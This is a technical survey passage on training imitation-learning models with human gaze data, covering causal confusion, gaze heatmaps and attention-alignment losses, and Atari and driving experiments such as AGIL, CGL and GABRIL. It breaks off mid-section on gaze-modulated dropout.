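# Training AI models on where people look: gaze and human attention as supervision beyond actions

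## What eye tracking records and how it enters training

Gaze supervision means training a machine-learning model on a record of where people looked, in addition to the usual record of what they did. A model that learns to drive from human driving normally gets camera images paired with the driver's steering and pedal use at each moment. A model that learns to read X-rays gets images paired with diagnoses. Eye tracking adds where the driver or radiologist was looking. Without an eye tracker, people can create a similar record, called a saliency annotation, by drawing or clicking on the parts of an image they think matter. Researchers have tried both kinds of record in video games, driving, robot manipulation, medical imaging and photo recognition.

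Gaze data is appealing because a recorded action does not show the reason for it. A driver who brakes at a crossing may have braked for a pedestrian, a red light or the car in front, and a video of the road paired with the brake signal does not show which. Where the driver was looking might show it. It is less clear how a model will use this information. It may learn to rely on the pedestrian, and so keep braking for pedestrians in the rain, at night and in another town. Or it may learn to reproduce human eye movements as an additional output while still braking for the wrong reason.

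### Behavior cloning and the brake light

Behavior cloning is the simplest way to learn from an expert. Researchers record what the expert saw and did at each moment, then train a model, called a policy, to predict the expert's actions from what the expert saw. The policy then acts on its own.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a now standard illustration of how this goes wrong. In this hypothetical example, two copies of the same network learn to drive from the same recordings. Copy A sees the windshield and the dashboard, while copy B sees the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the recordings well, but only B drives properly on the road, because A has learned to brake when a dashboard indicator is on, and that indicator lights up when the driver brakes.

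A's rule, "brake if the brake light is on", scores very well in training. Suppose a stop at a junction lasts 100 video frames. The rule gets the first frame wrong, because the driver has started to brake but the light is still off. It gets the next 99 right, then makes a second mistake when the driver lets go of the pedal. On the road, though, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so a car following this rule would never start to brake.

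This is causal confusion, in which the imitator relies on something that accompanied the expert's action instead of what prompted it. In image classifiers, the same failure is called shortcut learning. The misleading feature is often called a confounder, though the literature uses that word in two ways. In strict causal language, the confounder is the hidden common cause. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) follows this usage and applies the term to the hazard on the road, which makes the expert brake and so switches on the light. Papers on gaze tend to call the light itself the confounder, meaning a feature that predicts the right action in the training data without being a reason for it. The second usage is more convenient for discussing which parts of an image a model should ignore.

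Besides the thought experiment about the car, de Haan and colleagues tested the problem in three Atari games (Pong, Enduro and UpNDown) by printing a small symbol for the previous action onto each frame. Actions tend to repeat, so the symbol predicts the next one well. In Pong, the policy given the symbol predicted held-out expert actions better than the policy given the clean screen, but it earned lower rewards when it played. They found the same pattern in other researchers' earlier results on driving in a near-photorealistic video game. A policy that also received the car's recent path predicted the expert better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but drove worse. It covered about half the distance, needed 2.94 interventions against 1.30, and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38, though the collision counts varied a lot.

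So extra information can make a model trained by imitation worse, and the usual test on held-out data from the same source will not reveal it. That requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses conditions that differ from the training data, such as new distracting objects, different lighting, or another hospital.

De Haan's group proposed its own solution. With n candidate features, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of true causes. The group trained one policy that could act on any of these sets, then searched for the right set, either by asking the expert what to do in situations where different sets led to different actions or by letting the policy act on different sets and comparing the rewards. Besides recordings, this requires either an expert who is available to answer questions or an environment where the policy can fail safely. Gaze looks attractive by comparison because the expert already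 produces it while demonstrating.

### What gaze reveals about a task

Most eye trackers are cameras aimed at the eye. Current models film the pupil and the reflection of infrared light on the cornea, and software uses both to calculate where the eye is pointing. Some sit under a monitor and others are built into glasses. The output is a list of coordinates over time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Eye Movements* defines gaze location as the place in space at which the fovea points. The fovea is the small central patch of the retina that sees fine detail. It takes up 1% or less of the retina's surface but accounts for half of the visual cortex. Because the fovea is so small, people keep moving their eyes. The eye rests on one spot for a few tenths of a second (a fixation), then jumps to the next (a saccade).

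In a study of tea-making, these jumps mostly followed the task. Land, Mennie and Rusted (1999), in *The roles of vision and eye movements in the control of activities*, put a head-mounted eye camera on three people and had each make a cup of tea in a kitchen they had visited only once, before the utensils were moved. They then examined about 36,000 video frames one by one. Within each step of the job, fewer than 5% of fixations landed on anything irrelevant. On average, the eyes reached an object 0.56 seconds before the first sign of the hand moving toward it, and left for the next object 0.61 seconds before the hand had finished. About a third of the fixations on objects had an identifiable function: locating things needed later, directing a hand to a place, guiding one object toward another (the lid onto the kettle), or checking a state such as the water level.

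Hayhoe and Ballard (2005), in *Eye movements in natural behavior*, reviewed this work and described the same tight coupling in sandwich-making, driving and cricket. People gather information just when the task calls for it, and they look where the task requires even when something else in view is more eye-catching. For example, someone pouring tea watches the tip of the spout, and a batsman looks at the spot where the ball is about to bounce.

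That last finding restricts which gaze data are worth having. In much of the older eye-movement research, people viewed pictures without a task. *Eye guidance in natural vision* (Tatler, Hayhoe and colleagues, 2011) argues that the principles expected from such picture-viewing do not govern gaze during real activity. Gaze recorded while someone plays a game is therefore much stronger evidence about the game than gaze recorded while someone idly views a screenshot of it.

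Gaze is also hard to match to actions because the eyes move ahead of the hands. If the eyes are half a second ahead, the gaze point stored with a frame belongs to an action several frames later. Shifting the gaze record by a fixed amount would not fully fix this, because the lead varies. In *Cognitive load affects gaze dynamics during real-world tasks* (2025), people making tea fixed their eyes on an object 0.18 seconds before touching it when they had little else on their minds, but only 0.08 seconds before when they were under mental load.

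### What gaze leaves out

People use a lot of visual information that they never look at directly. Vater, Wolfe and Rosenholtz (2022), in *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks*, reviewed 60 studies of driving, walking and flying. Drivers use road markings in their peripheral vision to stay in their lane, and do so less well when the markings are missing on one side. Pedestrians notice an obstacle that suddenly appears in their path without glancing down at it. In sport, a player who has to watch several opponents may deliberately look at a point from which any of them is a short eye movement away, or keep the eyes still and follow everyone peripherally. The place the player looks at most may then contain nothing of interest. Vater and colleagues conclude that eye movements alone are a poor guide to what people took in from the periphery.

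If a driver never looks at the lane markings, a model trained to attend only where the driver looked will learn to ignore them, even though they are a good reason to steer.

Gaze recordings also miss some of what people do from memory or by touch. One of Land's tea-makers last saw the box of sweeteners 68 seconds before fetching it, so some of the information that guided the hand came from more than a minute earlier in the recording. The tea-makers rarely fixated on their own hands. A tap was adjusted several times by touch while the eyes stayed on the stream of water, and one person lifted the lid off the teapot while looking around the room.

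The opposite failure is to look at something and not register it. Hayhoe and Ballard describe an experiment in which people moved virtual bricks onto conveyor belts and, on some trials, a brick changed size on the way. When size didn't matter for the sorting, people rarely noticed the change, and some missed it even while their eyes were following the brick. The same problem occurs in radiology. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, found five papers that tested whether people searching medical images noticed unexpected objects in them, from a large breast mass to a cartoon gorilla.

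The brick experiment shows the limit most clearly. An eye tracker records where someone looks, but not which property of that place they are attending to, such as its size, color, motion, or what is printed on it. If the confounder is a hospital's label in the corner of a scan, a gaze map can separate it from the lungs, where the radiologist is looking. But if one hospital's scanner makes the lungs themselves look slightly grainier, the gaze map covers both the grain and the disease and cannot tell them apart. A gaze map also cannot fix the driving policy that failed because it had access to its own recent path, since the confounding information was spread over time and occupied no particular part of the image.

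Even in the favorable case, the argument assumes that the expert's gaze stays the same when the confounders change. For example, if someone switches the dashboard light on by hand, the driver should not look at it. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training game and driving policies on gaze, states this assumption explicitly and acknowledges that it will sometimes fail because experts get distracted. It can also fail because of the recording equipment. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) found that people steering a robot arm remotely look more at the gripper and less at the objects.

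### From gaze points to a map

A single gaze coordinate is a poor training target because the tracker has an error of around a degree, the fovea covers an area rather than a point, and much of the relevant looking happens just before or after the frame. Most methods therefore turn the points into a gaze heatmap, an image-sized map on which higher values mean more looking.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues build theirs by placing a two-dimensional bell curve (a Gaussian) on the gaze point of the current frame and adding weaker, slightly wider ones for the frames on either side:

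ḡᵢ = Σⱼ α^|j| · N( (xᵢ₊ⱼ, yᵢ₊ⱼ), γ²β^(−2|j|) I ), with j running from −k to k

Here (xᵢ₊ⱼ, yᵢ₊ⱼ) is the gaze point j frames away, α sets how quickly its weight fades with distance in time, γ is the width of the spot and β sets how fast the spot widens with that distance. The Atari experiments use α = 0.7, β = 0.99 and γ = 15, so a gaze point one frame away has a weight of 0.7, two frames away 0.49 and three frames away 0.34. The map is then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It can include gaze from future frames because training happens offline, when the whole recording is available.

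The sum also separates fixations from saccades without an extra step. With three frames on each side, a spot where the eyes rest for all seven frames gets a value of 1 + 2 × (0.7 + 0.49 + 0.34), or about 4.1, while a spot they cross in only one frame gets at most 1.

The drawback is that this marks gaze only coarsely. The Atari screens in that study are 84 by 84 pixels, so one standard deviation to either side of the gaze point spans about a third of the picture's width. The spot therefore also covers anything misleading near what the player was watching.

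Many current models are transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as one input token. A heatmap has to be expressed patch by patch before it can be compared with such a model. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) does this for vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies built on a pretrained vision-language model that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its heatmaps come from a network that predicts human gaze, but heatmaps from an eye tracker can be converted the same way. The method averages the heatmaps over a window of frames, with the most weight on the current one, adds up the values inside each patch, and divides each sum by the total over the whole image. On a 16 by 16 grid, this gives 256 numbers that sum to one. For a toy image with four patches whose sums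 are 35, 5, 5 and 5, the total is 50 and the gaze distribution is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1).

### Four ways to use it

The most direct option is to give the gaze map to the model as input, either as an additional image channel next to red, green and blue or as a filter on the image. AGIL, a 2018 game-playing model, runs one pathway on the raw image and another on the image multiplied by the gaze map, which darkens regions nobody looked at, and averages the results. The policy still needs a gaze map with every frame after training, so when a robot runs it, either someone has to keep wearing the tracker or a second network has to predict the gaze. That second network learned from the same recordings as the policy, so there is no particular reason to expect its predictions to hold up when the scene changes, which is when the policy would need them to.

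Another option is to train the network to predict both the person's action and where they were looking. GRIL, a method for flying drones, works this way. Predicting gaze is meant to make the shared layers pick out the objects the person looked at. The policy needs no eye tracker at test time, because its gaze output can be ignored. But the part of the network that chooses the action may not use the features that predict gaze, so a policy could predict looks at the pedestrian very accurately and still brake in response to the dashboard light.

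An attention-alignment loss penalizes the mismatch between a map of human attention and a map of what the model weighs heavily. Many networks contain something that can be read as such a map. In a transformer, it is the model attention, the weights with which a layer reads its input tokens. In an older convolutional network, it can be the strength of activity at each position. Banayeeanzade and colleagues take the squared difference everywhere, which penalizes both neglect of what the player watched and activity elsewhere. An earlier Atari method, CGL, penalizes the model only for ignoring places where the human looked, so the model can use the periphery too. Both versions need the human map only during training. The deployed policy runs on camera images alone, at the same speed as before.

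Finally, gaze can decide which parts of the image stay sharp. The region around the gaze point keeps its full resolution, and the rest is blurred, shrunk or cropped away, which roughly imitates the retina. A policy that receives such images when deployed needs a gaze point, which again has to be predicted. Ishida and colleagues avoided this requirement by altering only the training images. They left the area around the predicted gaze point intact, mixed a fractal pattern into the surroundings, and then gave the finished policy ordinary camera images. The idea is that a policy trained on many images with scrambled surroundings learns not to depend on them.

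### The alignment loss, worked through

For transformers the usual form of the alignment penalty is

L = L_action + λ · KL(G‖S)

L_action is the ordinary imitation loss, small when the policy reproduces the expert's movements. G is the gaze distribution over patches and S is the model's attention over the same patches. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another:

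KL(G‖S) = Σⱼ Gⱼ · ln(Gⱼ / Sⱼ)

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The number λ sets how much the match counts relative to the actions.

The toy gaze distribution above is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and a model that spreads its attention evenly puts 0.25 on each patch. The first patch contributes 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.25) = 0.72 to the divergence. Each of the other three contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.25) = −0.09, together −0.27, so the total is about 0.45. If training moves the attention to (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), the divergence becomes 0.39 − 0.21, or about 0.18. Moving attention toward the patch the person looked at has reduced the penalty by more than half.

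A model that concentrates even more on the first patch, putting 0.97 there and 0.01 on each of the others, has a divergence of about 0.46, slightly worse than the model with no preference. The penalty is lowest when the model copies the human spread, stray glances included, so even if only the first patch matters, a model that has learned this perfectly is still penalized. The loss therefore trains a model to look where the person looked. Whether the model also learns to use the right features depends on how well the person's gaze matched what the task required.

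A second gap is that the penalty does not directly constrain the attention used to produce the action. Pani and Yang apply it only to the attention weights from a summary of the written instruction to the image patches, in the last layer of the vision-language part. The tokens that produce the movement have their own attention weights and may attend to all the earlier tokens. The penalty therefore affects the information in those earlier tokens, but does not determine which of it is used to produce the movement.

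Researchers choose the weight of the gaze penalty, λ, by trial and error. In the toy example with even attention, λ = 0.001 adds 0.00045 to the loss and λ = 10 adds 4.5. Pani and Yang tested λ = 0.001, 0.01 and 10 on four sets of simulated robot tasks. The robot succeeded 82.0% of the time without the penalty, 90.8% with λ = 0.001, 82.2% with 0.01 and 41.6% with 10. They interpret this as a sign that gaze works best as a gentle bias. That is plausible, but it also means that the useful range is narrow and that a weight that helps in one setting may have no effect or do harm in another.

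### Two tests for a claimed benefit

Papers in this field usually report that a model trained with gaze beats one trained without it. The gaze-trained model may do better because it relies on better features, but it may also have learned the task a bit faster or benefited from having an extra penalty, whatever the penalty contained. Two further comparisons help distinguish these explanations.

One is the shift-specific gain, which is the improvement under changed conditions minus the improvement under familiar ones. Suppose a driving model trained in daylight completes 80% of its routes by day and 50% at night, and with gaze supervision it completes 90% by day and 60% at night. Both rates rise by ten points, so the shift-specific gain is zero. The model drives better, but its completion rate still drops by 30 points at night. If the figures with gaze supervision were instead 82% by day and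 65% at night, the gains would be 2 and 15 points and the shift-specific gain 13. This pattern would be expected if the model had stopped relying on something that holds only in daylight.

The shift-specific gain has two weaknesses. A model that already succeeds 96% of the time by day can improve by at most four points there, so even a general improvement will look specific to the night. The measure is also noisy, because it combines four measured success rates and robot studies often run few trials. Ishida and colleagues ran 16 per condition. With 16 trials and a true success rate near one half, each rate has a standard error of 12.5 points and the shift-specific gain has a standard error of 25 points, so a gain of 13 points would be very weak evidence of a real effect.

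The other comparison replaces the human map with a control target, which keeps the loss but removes the human information. The control might be random noise, a uniform map, a fixed spot in the center of the image, an inverted human map, or a computer-generated map. Suppose recorded gaze raises a robot's success rate from 60% to 70%, and a fixed central spot raises it to 69%. Then nine of the ten points can be gained without eye tracking. Perhaps the objects are usually in the middle of the table, or perhaps any consistent constraint on the attention weights keeps the model from relying on accidental features of the training images. If the inverted map also gave 69%, the central location would not matter either.

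What a study can rule out depends on which substitute it compares with recorded gaze. Beating random noise shows little, because a target that changes arbitrarily from frame to frame may itself harm training. A central spot is harder to beat because people do look at the middle of things. A computer-generated outline of the relevant object is harder still. If it works as well as recorded gaze, the study shows only that marking the relevant region helped and that this didn't require eye tracking.

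A result can pass either test and fail the other. Real gaze may beat every substitute but help just as much by day as at night, which would mean it carries information about the task but offers no special protection against change. Or gaze may help only at night, and a central spot may help equally well. A more informative experiment would also test the substitute under both conditions. The copy trained on gaze would then have to beat the copy trained on the central spot at night, and by a wider margin than in daylight.

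## Atari players trained on where people looked

Atari video games suit gaze research because everything that matters happens on one small screen, the player's eyes stay on it, and the score measures performance. Researchers can also add something misleading to the screen and measure how much worse a policy plays, which would be hard to do safely when driving on a road.

### Recording players one frame at a time

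Much of the early work came from the University of Texas at Austin. *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2020) is a dataset of 117 hours of play by four amateurs in 20 games, with about 8 million actions and 329 million gaze samples. The game paused after every frame until the player pressed a key, and holding a key down ran it at 20 frames a second instead of the usual 60.

The pauses deal with the lag between seeing and acting. In Breakout, where the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball, one move made at full speed came 287 milliseconds, or 17 frames, after the frame that prompted it. A model trained on that recording would pair the move with the wrong frame. Pausing also let the players look at everything they needed before deciding, and in eight games their best scores were comparable to the world records or better.

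*AGIL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) used an earlier, smaller set of recordings from three players and eight games. It first trained a network to predict gaze, then trained a policy that receives both the plain screen and a gaze-filtered copy. The filter helped most in crowded games. The policy's accuracy in predicting the player's next move rose from 46.0% to 61.6% in Seaquest and from 54.6% to 70.6% in Ms. Pac-Man, but did not rise in Freeway.

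Their explanation, which has little to do with confounders, is that gaze reveals the player's goal. In Seaquest, for example, a submarine may have one enemy to its left and an identical one above it, and the right move depends on which one the player is after.

The effect on game scores is harder to interpret because one game, Breakout, skews the average. On the full dataset, AGIL raised scores by 115% on average, or 61% without Breakout. Its Breakout score rose 1,138%, from 1.3 points to 16.1, while the human players averaged 440 points in 15 minutes.

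### A penalty in place of a second pathway

AGIL needs a gaze prediction for every frame it plays. In *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, Saran and Short (2020) looked for a way to avoid this. They first compared maps of human gaze with the attention of agents that had learned six of the games by trial and error. The agents' attention matched human gaze best when both came from the same game, but in Breakout the agent also attended to regions outside the human gaze map. So the places people look at probably matter, but they may not be the only ones that do.

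Their coverage-based gaze loss (CGL) is designed to account for this. The last convolutional layer of the policy network produces a coarse grid of activity. CGL reduces it to one number per cell, rescales the numbers to sum to one, and adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the earlier worked example, with the gaze map as G and the activity map as S. Cells where nobody looked contribute nothing to the sum, so the network should be free to use them.

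In practice, activity in the periphery is still partly constrained. The activity values have to sum to one, so more activity there leaves a smaller share for the place the player looked at.

With 15 minutes of demonstrations per game, CGL raised behavior cloning's scores in 19 of the 20 games, and by 95% on average across all 20. Most of that average gain again comes from one game, Montezuma's Revenge, where the score rose from 100 to 1,200. Without it, the average gain is 42%. With 300 minutes of demonstrations, CGL raised scores in all 20 games, by 86% on average.

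Saran and Short also checked whether AGIL's advantage came from gaze or from its larger network by feeding the plain screen into both of its pathways. With 300 minutes of data, this gaze-free network beat ordinary cloning by 28%, and AGIL beat ordinary cloning by 52%. So more than half of AGIL's gain may have come from the extra parameters, while the rest depended on having predicted gaze during play. With 15 minutes of data, the figures were 1% and 10%, so network size explains little of the gain when demonstrations are scarce.

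Another control replaced the gaze heatmap with a motion heatmap, the difference between the first and last of four consecutive frames. Saran and Short tested it on a harder form of imitation, in which the learner sees a video of the expert's game but has to infer the key presses. With 300 minutes of data, CGL improved scores by an average of 344% with gaze and 213% with motion. Gaze's advantage comes entirely from Centipede, where gaze added 4,460% and motion 1,894%. Without Centipede, the averages are 101% for gaze and 108% for motion.

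Some games could not have shown a difference between the two maps. In Ms. Pac-Man, the gaze-trained and motion-trained policies both scored exactly 210 in every episode, which suggests that both had settled into the same few moves. The control is still informative, because in all but one game, a map that a computer can make without human gaze data did as well as human gaze. But Saran and Short did not try the motion map with ordinary behavior cloning, the method that produced the 95% figure.

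### GABRIL's loss and its proof

Unlike AGIL and CGL, GABRIL began as a remedy for causal confusion. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested it in simulated driving and in Atari games. For the Atari tests, they recorded 1,160 minutes of play in 15 games, at 10 to 20 frames a second and without pauses. At that speed, a reaction time of 250 to 300 milliseconds spans roughly three to six frames, so there is good reason to use their time-smoothed gaze mask, which blends in gaze from neighboring frames.

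The loss compares this mask with the activity of the policy network. An image encoder, ψ, turns a screen o into a stack of small grids, one for each feature it has learned to detect. GABRIL takes the absolute values, averages them across the stack at each position, applies a softmax so that the positions sum to one, and enlarges the result to the size of the screen. Calling these steps φ, the full loss is

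L = L_BC + λ · (1/NM) · Σᵢ ‖φ(ψ(oᵢ)) − gᵢ‖²

Here L_BC is the ordinary behavior cloning loss, gᵢ is the gaze mask for frame i, N is the number of frames, and M is the number of pixels in a mask. For Atari, λ is 10. The steps in φ have no parameters, so training can lower the penalty only by changing the encoder.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues support the loss with a proposition. Let s stand for everything that ought to determine the next move and t for the confounders. The notation do(s, t) means that someone sets both by hand instead of waiting for them to occur. A policy π is robust if changing the confounders alone does not change its behavior:

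P(π(o) | do(s, t)) = P(π(o) | do(s, t′)) for all s, t and t′

Proposition 1 states that a policy is robust if two assumptions hold:

- The expert's gaze ignores the confounders, so P(g | do(s, t)) = P(g | do(s, t′)).
- The gaze map is invertible, meaning that anyone who had the map could recover all of the encoder's features from it: ψ(o) = φ⁻¹(g).

The proof is short. The policy chooses its action from the features, so if the features can be recovered from the gaze map, the action depends only on the gaze map. The gaze map does not change with the confounders, so the action doesn't either.

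Invertibility is undesirable because features that can be recovered from a gaze map contain no information beyond the gaze map, so the policy would have to play using only where a person looked. In Seaquest, the map would show that the player looked at something to the left, but not whether to shoot it or rescue it. In Breakout, it might show where the ball was but not the paddle, if the player followed the paddle in peripheral vision.

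Banayeeanzade and colleagues concede this, noting that a policy that always takes the same action is also robust, and that an encoder that keeps only the gaze information will not produce good actions. They therefore want features that predict gaze but also contain much other information. This means φ is not invertible in practice, so the proposition does not apply to the network they train.

It is reasonable to suspect that the penalty keeps the player from relying on places where nobody looked. But the penalty only pushes activity down there, and weak activity can still carry information. The next layer can multiply a faint signal by a large weight, so a misleading symbol in a corner people ignored could still decide the move. Only an experiment can show how often that happens.

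### What the confounded games display

The usual experiment, from de Haan and colleagues, prints a number for the previous action on each frame. During testing, the number stays on the screen and shows the policy's own previous action, so a policy that copies it keeps repeating the same action. If it moves left once, the screen shows the number for left, and it moves left again. Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) confirm in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that they scored their policies with the number still displayed. Banayeeanzade and colleagues adopt de Haan's version without describing the display during play, so presumably theirs works the same way.

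The normal and confounded results therefore come from different policies, each playing only the version of the game it trained on. The difference between the two gains shows how much more gaze helps when training offers an easy shortcut. This is close to a shift-specific gain, but the shift comes from the policy's own behavior, not from a change to the game.

The number is also an easy confounder to handle with gaze. It sits in the lower left corner, away from most of the action. Saran and Short, who ran their own confounded test, added it to the Atari-HEAD frames afterward. Because the players had never seen it, the assumption that players don't look at the confounder was guaranteed to hold.

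A harder version of the problem can occur without a printed number, because a policy that sees several recent frames can often work out the previous action from how things moved. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that GABRIL is not designed for it.

The "normal" games also have confounders. In Pong, Park and colleagues found that a policy trained with the score visible played poorly whether or not the score was shown during play, while one trained with the score hidden played well in both cases. Some of the gain in normal games may therefore also come from ignoring misleading features.

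### Gains with and without the printed number

Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared GABRIL with AGIL, CGL and several other methods, two of which are especially useful for comparison.

*Gaze-Informed Multi-Objective Imitation Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Bera, Goecks and colleagues, 2021) introduces GRIL, a method tested on a simulated drone that had to find a truck in a forest. Camera images, depth images and motion readings pass through shared layers to two outputs, one for the joystick commands and one for the gaze point. The loss is a weighted sum of the squared errors of both. The drone completed more searches than one trained without gaze. A later version of the work, *Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction*, also reports success in scenarios absent from the training data.

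OREO, Park and colleagues' method, works without gaze data. It first trains a network to compress game frames into a vocabulary of 512 codes. Things that look alike, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same or similar codes. While the policy trains, OREO switches off each code with a probability of one half, which hides every part of the screen that has that code. The printed number is therefore often hidden, so the policy has to learn to use other objects too.

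Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained eight policies for each method and game, and tested each policy with 100 random seeds. The gains below are relative to behavior cloning in the same version of the games. The last column, calculated from their scores for each game, shows the average share of its normal score that each method loses when the number is present.

| Method | Use of gaze | Mean gain, normal | Mean gain, confounded | Average loss from the number |
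|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | None | – | – | 30% |
| GABRIL | Penalty on activity | 13.0% | 27.1% | 22% |
| GRIL | Extra output | 5.2% | 12.8% | 25% |
| AGIL | Filter on the input | 3.5% | 8.0% | 26% |
| CGL | Penalty for missed regions | 1.4% | 0.8% | 30% |
| OREO | None | 13.0% | 11.3% | 31% |
| OREO with GABRIL | Penalty on activity | 21.9% | 29.3% | 24% |

The 179% in the abstract of the GABRIL paper compares one improvement with another. It is not a rise in game scores.

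In the normal games, OREO does exactly as well as GABRIL, so a gain of this size doesn't require an eye tracker. In the confounded games, GABRIL's gain doubles, while OREO's falls slightly. Park and colleagues' own results for OREO fit this pattern. Across 27 games, it added 33 points in the normal games and 32 in the confounded ones, with scores expressed as a percentage of human performance. OREO seems to improve policies in general, while GABRIL adds some protection against this particular shortcut. The two also work well together, as one would expect if they help in different ways. The largest gains, 22.7% and 32.7%, came from combining GABRIL with gaze-modulated dropout, a technique from driving research.

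The protection is partial, since the number still lowers a GABRIL policy's score by 22%. It is also unclear how much of the protection depends on human gaze, because Banayeeanzade and colleagues did not test a control target such as a fixed spot in the center of the screen. Such a spot would also push activity away from the number in the lower left corner, and it would require no gaze recording.

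If recorded gaze proves necessary, a small amount may be enough. GABRIL still performed reasonably well in Seaquest and Demon Attack with only 20% of the gaze data.

### Percentages and points

Average percentages can exaggerate the difference in how much gaze helps between the two versions of the games. In Seaquest, GABRIL raises the score from 506 to 675 in the normal game, a gain of 169 points, and from 406 to 568 with the number present, a gain of 162. The gain is slightly smaller in points in the confounded game, but it rises from 33% to 40% because the baseline policy scores lower there.

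In Qbert, GABRIL helps clearly more in the confounded game, where it adds 2,243 points, than in the normal one, where it adds 660. But the number in the training images had cut ordinary cloning's score from 8,646 to 3,597, and GABRIL raises it only to 5,840. Removing the number would have helped far more than adding gaze. In 11 of the 15 games, GABRIL with the number scores lower than ordinary cloning without it.

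GABRIL's gain is larger in the confounded version in 13 of the 15 games when measured in percent, but in only 10 when measured in points. If the number made no difference to the gain, chance would still produce a count of 10 or more about one time in seven. OREO's gain in points is larger in the confounded version in only five games. Together, these results are decent evidence that gaze helps more when the number is there, but weaker evidence than a jump from 13% to 27% suggests.

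Very low starting scores distort average percentage gains the most. Saran and Short also added CGL to T-REX, a method that infers a reward from ranked demonstrations, and report an average gain of 390%. That average includes a 3,567% gain in Frostbite, where the score rose from 1 point to 37, while the human players averaged more than 31,000.

### Why CGL's gain shrank

CGL's row in the table is the most surprising. On the eleven games that appear in both studies, Saran and Short found that CGL improved behavior cloning by 45% with 15 minutes of data and by 70% with 300 minutes. Banayeeanzade and colleagues, who had about 77 minutes per game, found an improvement of 2%. The amount of data can't explain the difference, because 77 minutes falls between 15 and 300.

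CGL's protection against the printed number also disappeared in the newer study, where the number lowered both CGL's and ordinary cloning's scores by 30%. Saran and Short had found that it lowered ordinary cloning's score by 48% and CGL's by 34%. They also report that CGL beat ordinary cloning by 571% when both trained with the number, but this margin falls to 100% without the game Hero, where cloning fell to 110 points and CGL reached 10,038.

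Weak baselines explain part of this. With 300 minutes of data, CGL added an average of 119% in the five games where Saran and Short's cloning policies scored lower than the later study's, and 29% in the six where they scored higher. The scores are only roughly comparable because the two studies ran the games somewhat differently, but the pattern suggests that CGL mostly helped policies that had trained badly.

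Chance and tuning may explain part of the remaining 29%. In eight of Saran and Short's 20 games, ordinary cloning scored lower with 300 minutes of demonstrations than with 15. In Alien, the score fell from 1,575 to 694. More data should not make a policy worse, so scores probably varied a lot between training runs. Saran and Short appear to have trained one policy per setting.

They also chose the weight of the gaze penalty from seven values, while ordinary cloning had no equivalent setting. If they picked the best-scoring weight for each game, the best of seven runs would beat a single cloning run seven times out of eight even if the penalty did nothing. That alone would produce improvements in 17 or 18 of 20 games, close to the 19 and 20 they found. Averaging over eight policies, as Banayeeanzade and colleagues did, removes much of this noise.

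The recordings also differ. Players who can pause look around more before each move, so Atari-HEAD's gaze maps may contain more useful information than maps from continuous play, and CGL might work better with them. Banayeeanzade and colleagues could have checked this by running their comparison on Atari-HEAD, but they dropped that dataset after ordinary cloning did poorly on it in early trials.

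## Driving models trained on drivers' gaze

A driver in a city sees dozens of things at once, but usually only one or two determine what to do next. Braking also coincides with many things that don't cause it. When a driver stops at a red light, the cars alongside stop too, cross traffic starts moving, and the car's speed falls to zero. A model trained on recordings of these stops could rely on any of these cues instead of the light. Unlike the number on the Atari screens, these confounders occur naturally and don't stay in one corner of the picture.

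*Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents* (Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues, 2024) describes a driving model, Learning by Cheating, that behaved this way. It sometimes stopped at a red light, then set off when the opposing traffic moved, although the light was still red. It seemed to have trouble starting and stopping mainly when no other vehicles were around, which suggests that it used them as cues. The researchers also blurred one part of the camera image at a time to see which parts affected the model's output. At one red light, most of the effect came from irrelevant regions such as the base of the traffic light.

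### Recording what drivers look at

*Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention* (Palazzi, Abati and colleagues, 2017) presents DR(eye)VE, the first large public collection of driver gaze. Eight drivers wore eye-tracking glasses on 74 five-minute drives on real roads, by day and night and in sun and rain. They mostly looked toward the vanishing point of the road. Their gaze was far from its usual place in only about 20% of the 555,000 frames, and in some of those they were glancing at things like advertisements. For most frames, a gaze map therefore contains little more information than a fixed spot near the middle of the image, so training on such a spot is a demanding control for driving models trained on gaze.

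Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2017) built the BDD-A dataset, described in *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations*, to capture more of the rare moments when something goes wrong. They selected 1,232 clips of braking in busy places and showed them to 45 people with driving experience, who imagined that they were driving instructors and pressed a key whenever a student driver would need a warning. At least four people watched each clip, and the researchers combined their gaze into one map, which removes many stray glances and can mark several important objects at once. Other people then compared these lab maps with in-car maps of the same clips, and in 71% of trials they chose the lab map as closer to where a good driver would look.

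The drawback is that the viewers were not the drivers, so a policy trained on these maps would combine one person's braking with other people's attention. Even a perfect recording of the driver's gaze would have limits. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of such datasets, points out that gaze recordings show where drivers looked, not where they should have looked to be safe.

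### Dropout guided by gaze

Early work on using gaze to improve the driving itself built on dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning*, made dropout more likely where the driver wasn't looking. With a gaze map G scaled from 0 to 1 and a maximum dropout rate p, the probability of keeping the feature at position (i, j) is

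keep(i, j) = 1 − p + p · G(i, j)

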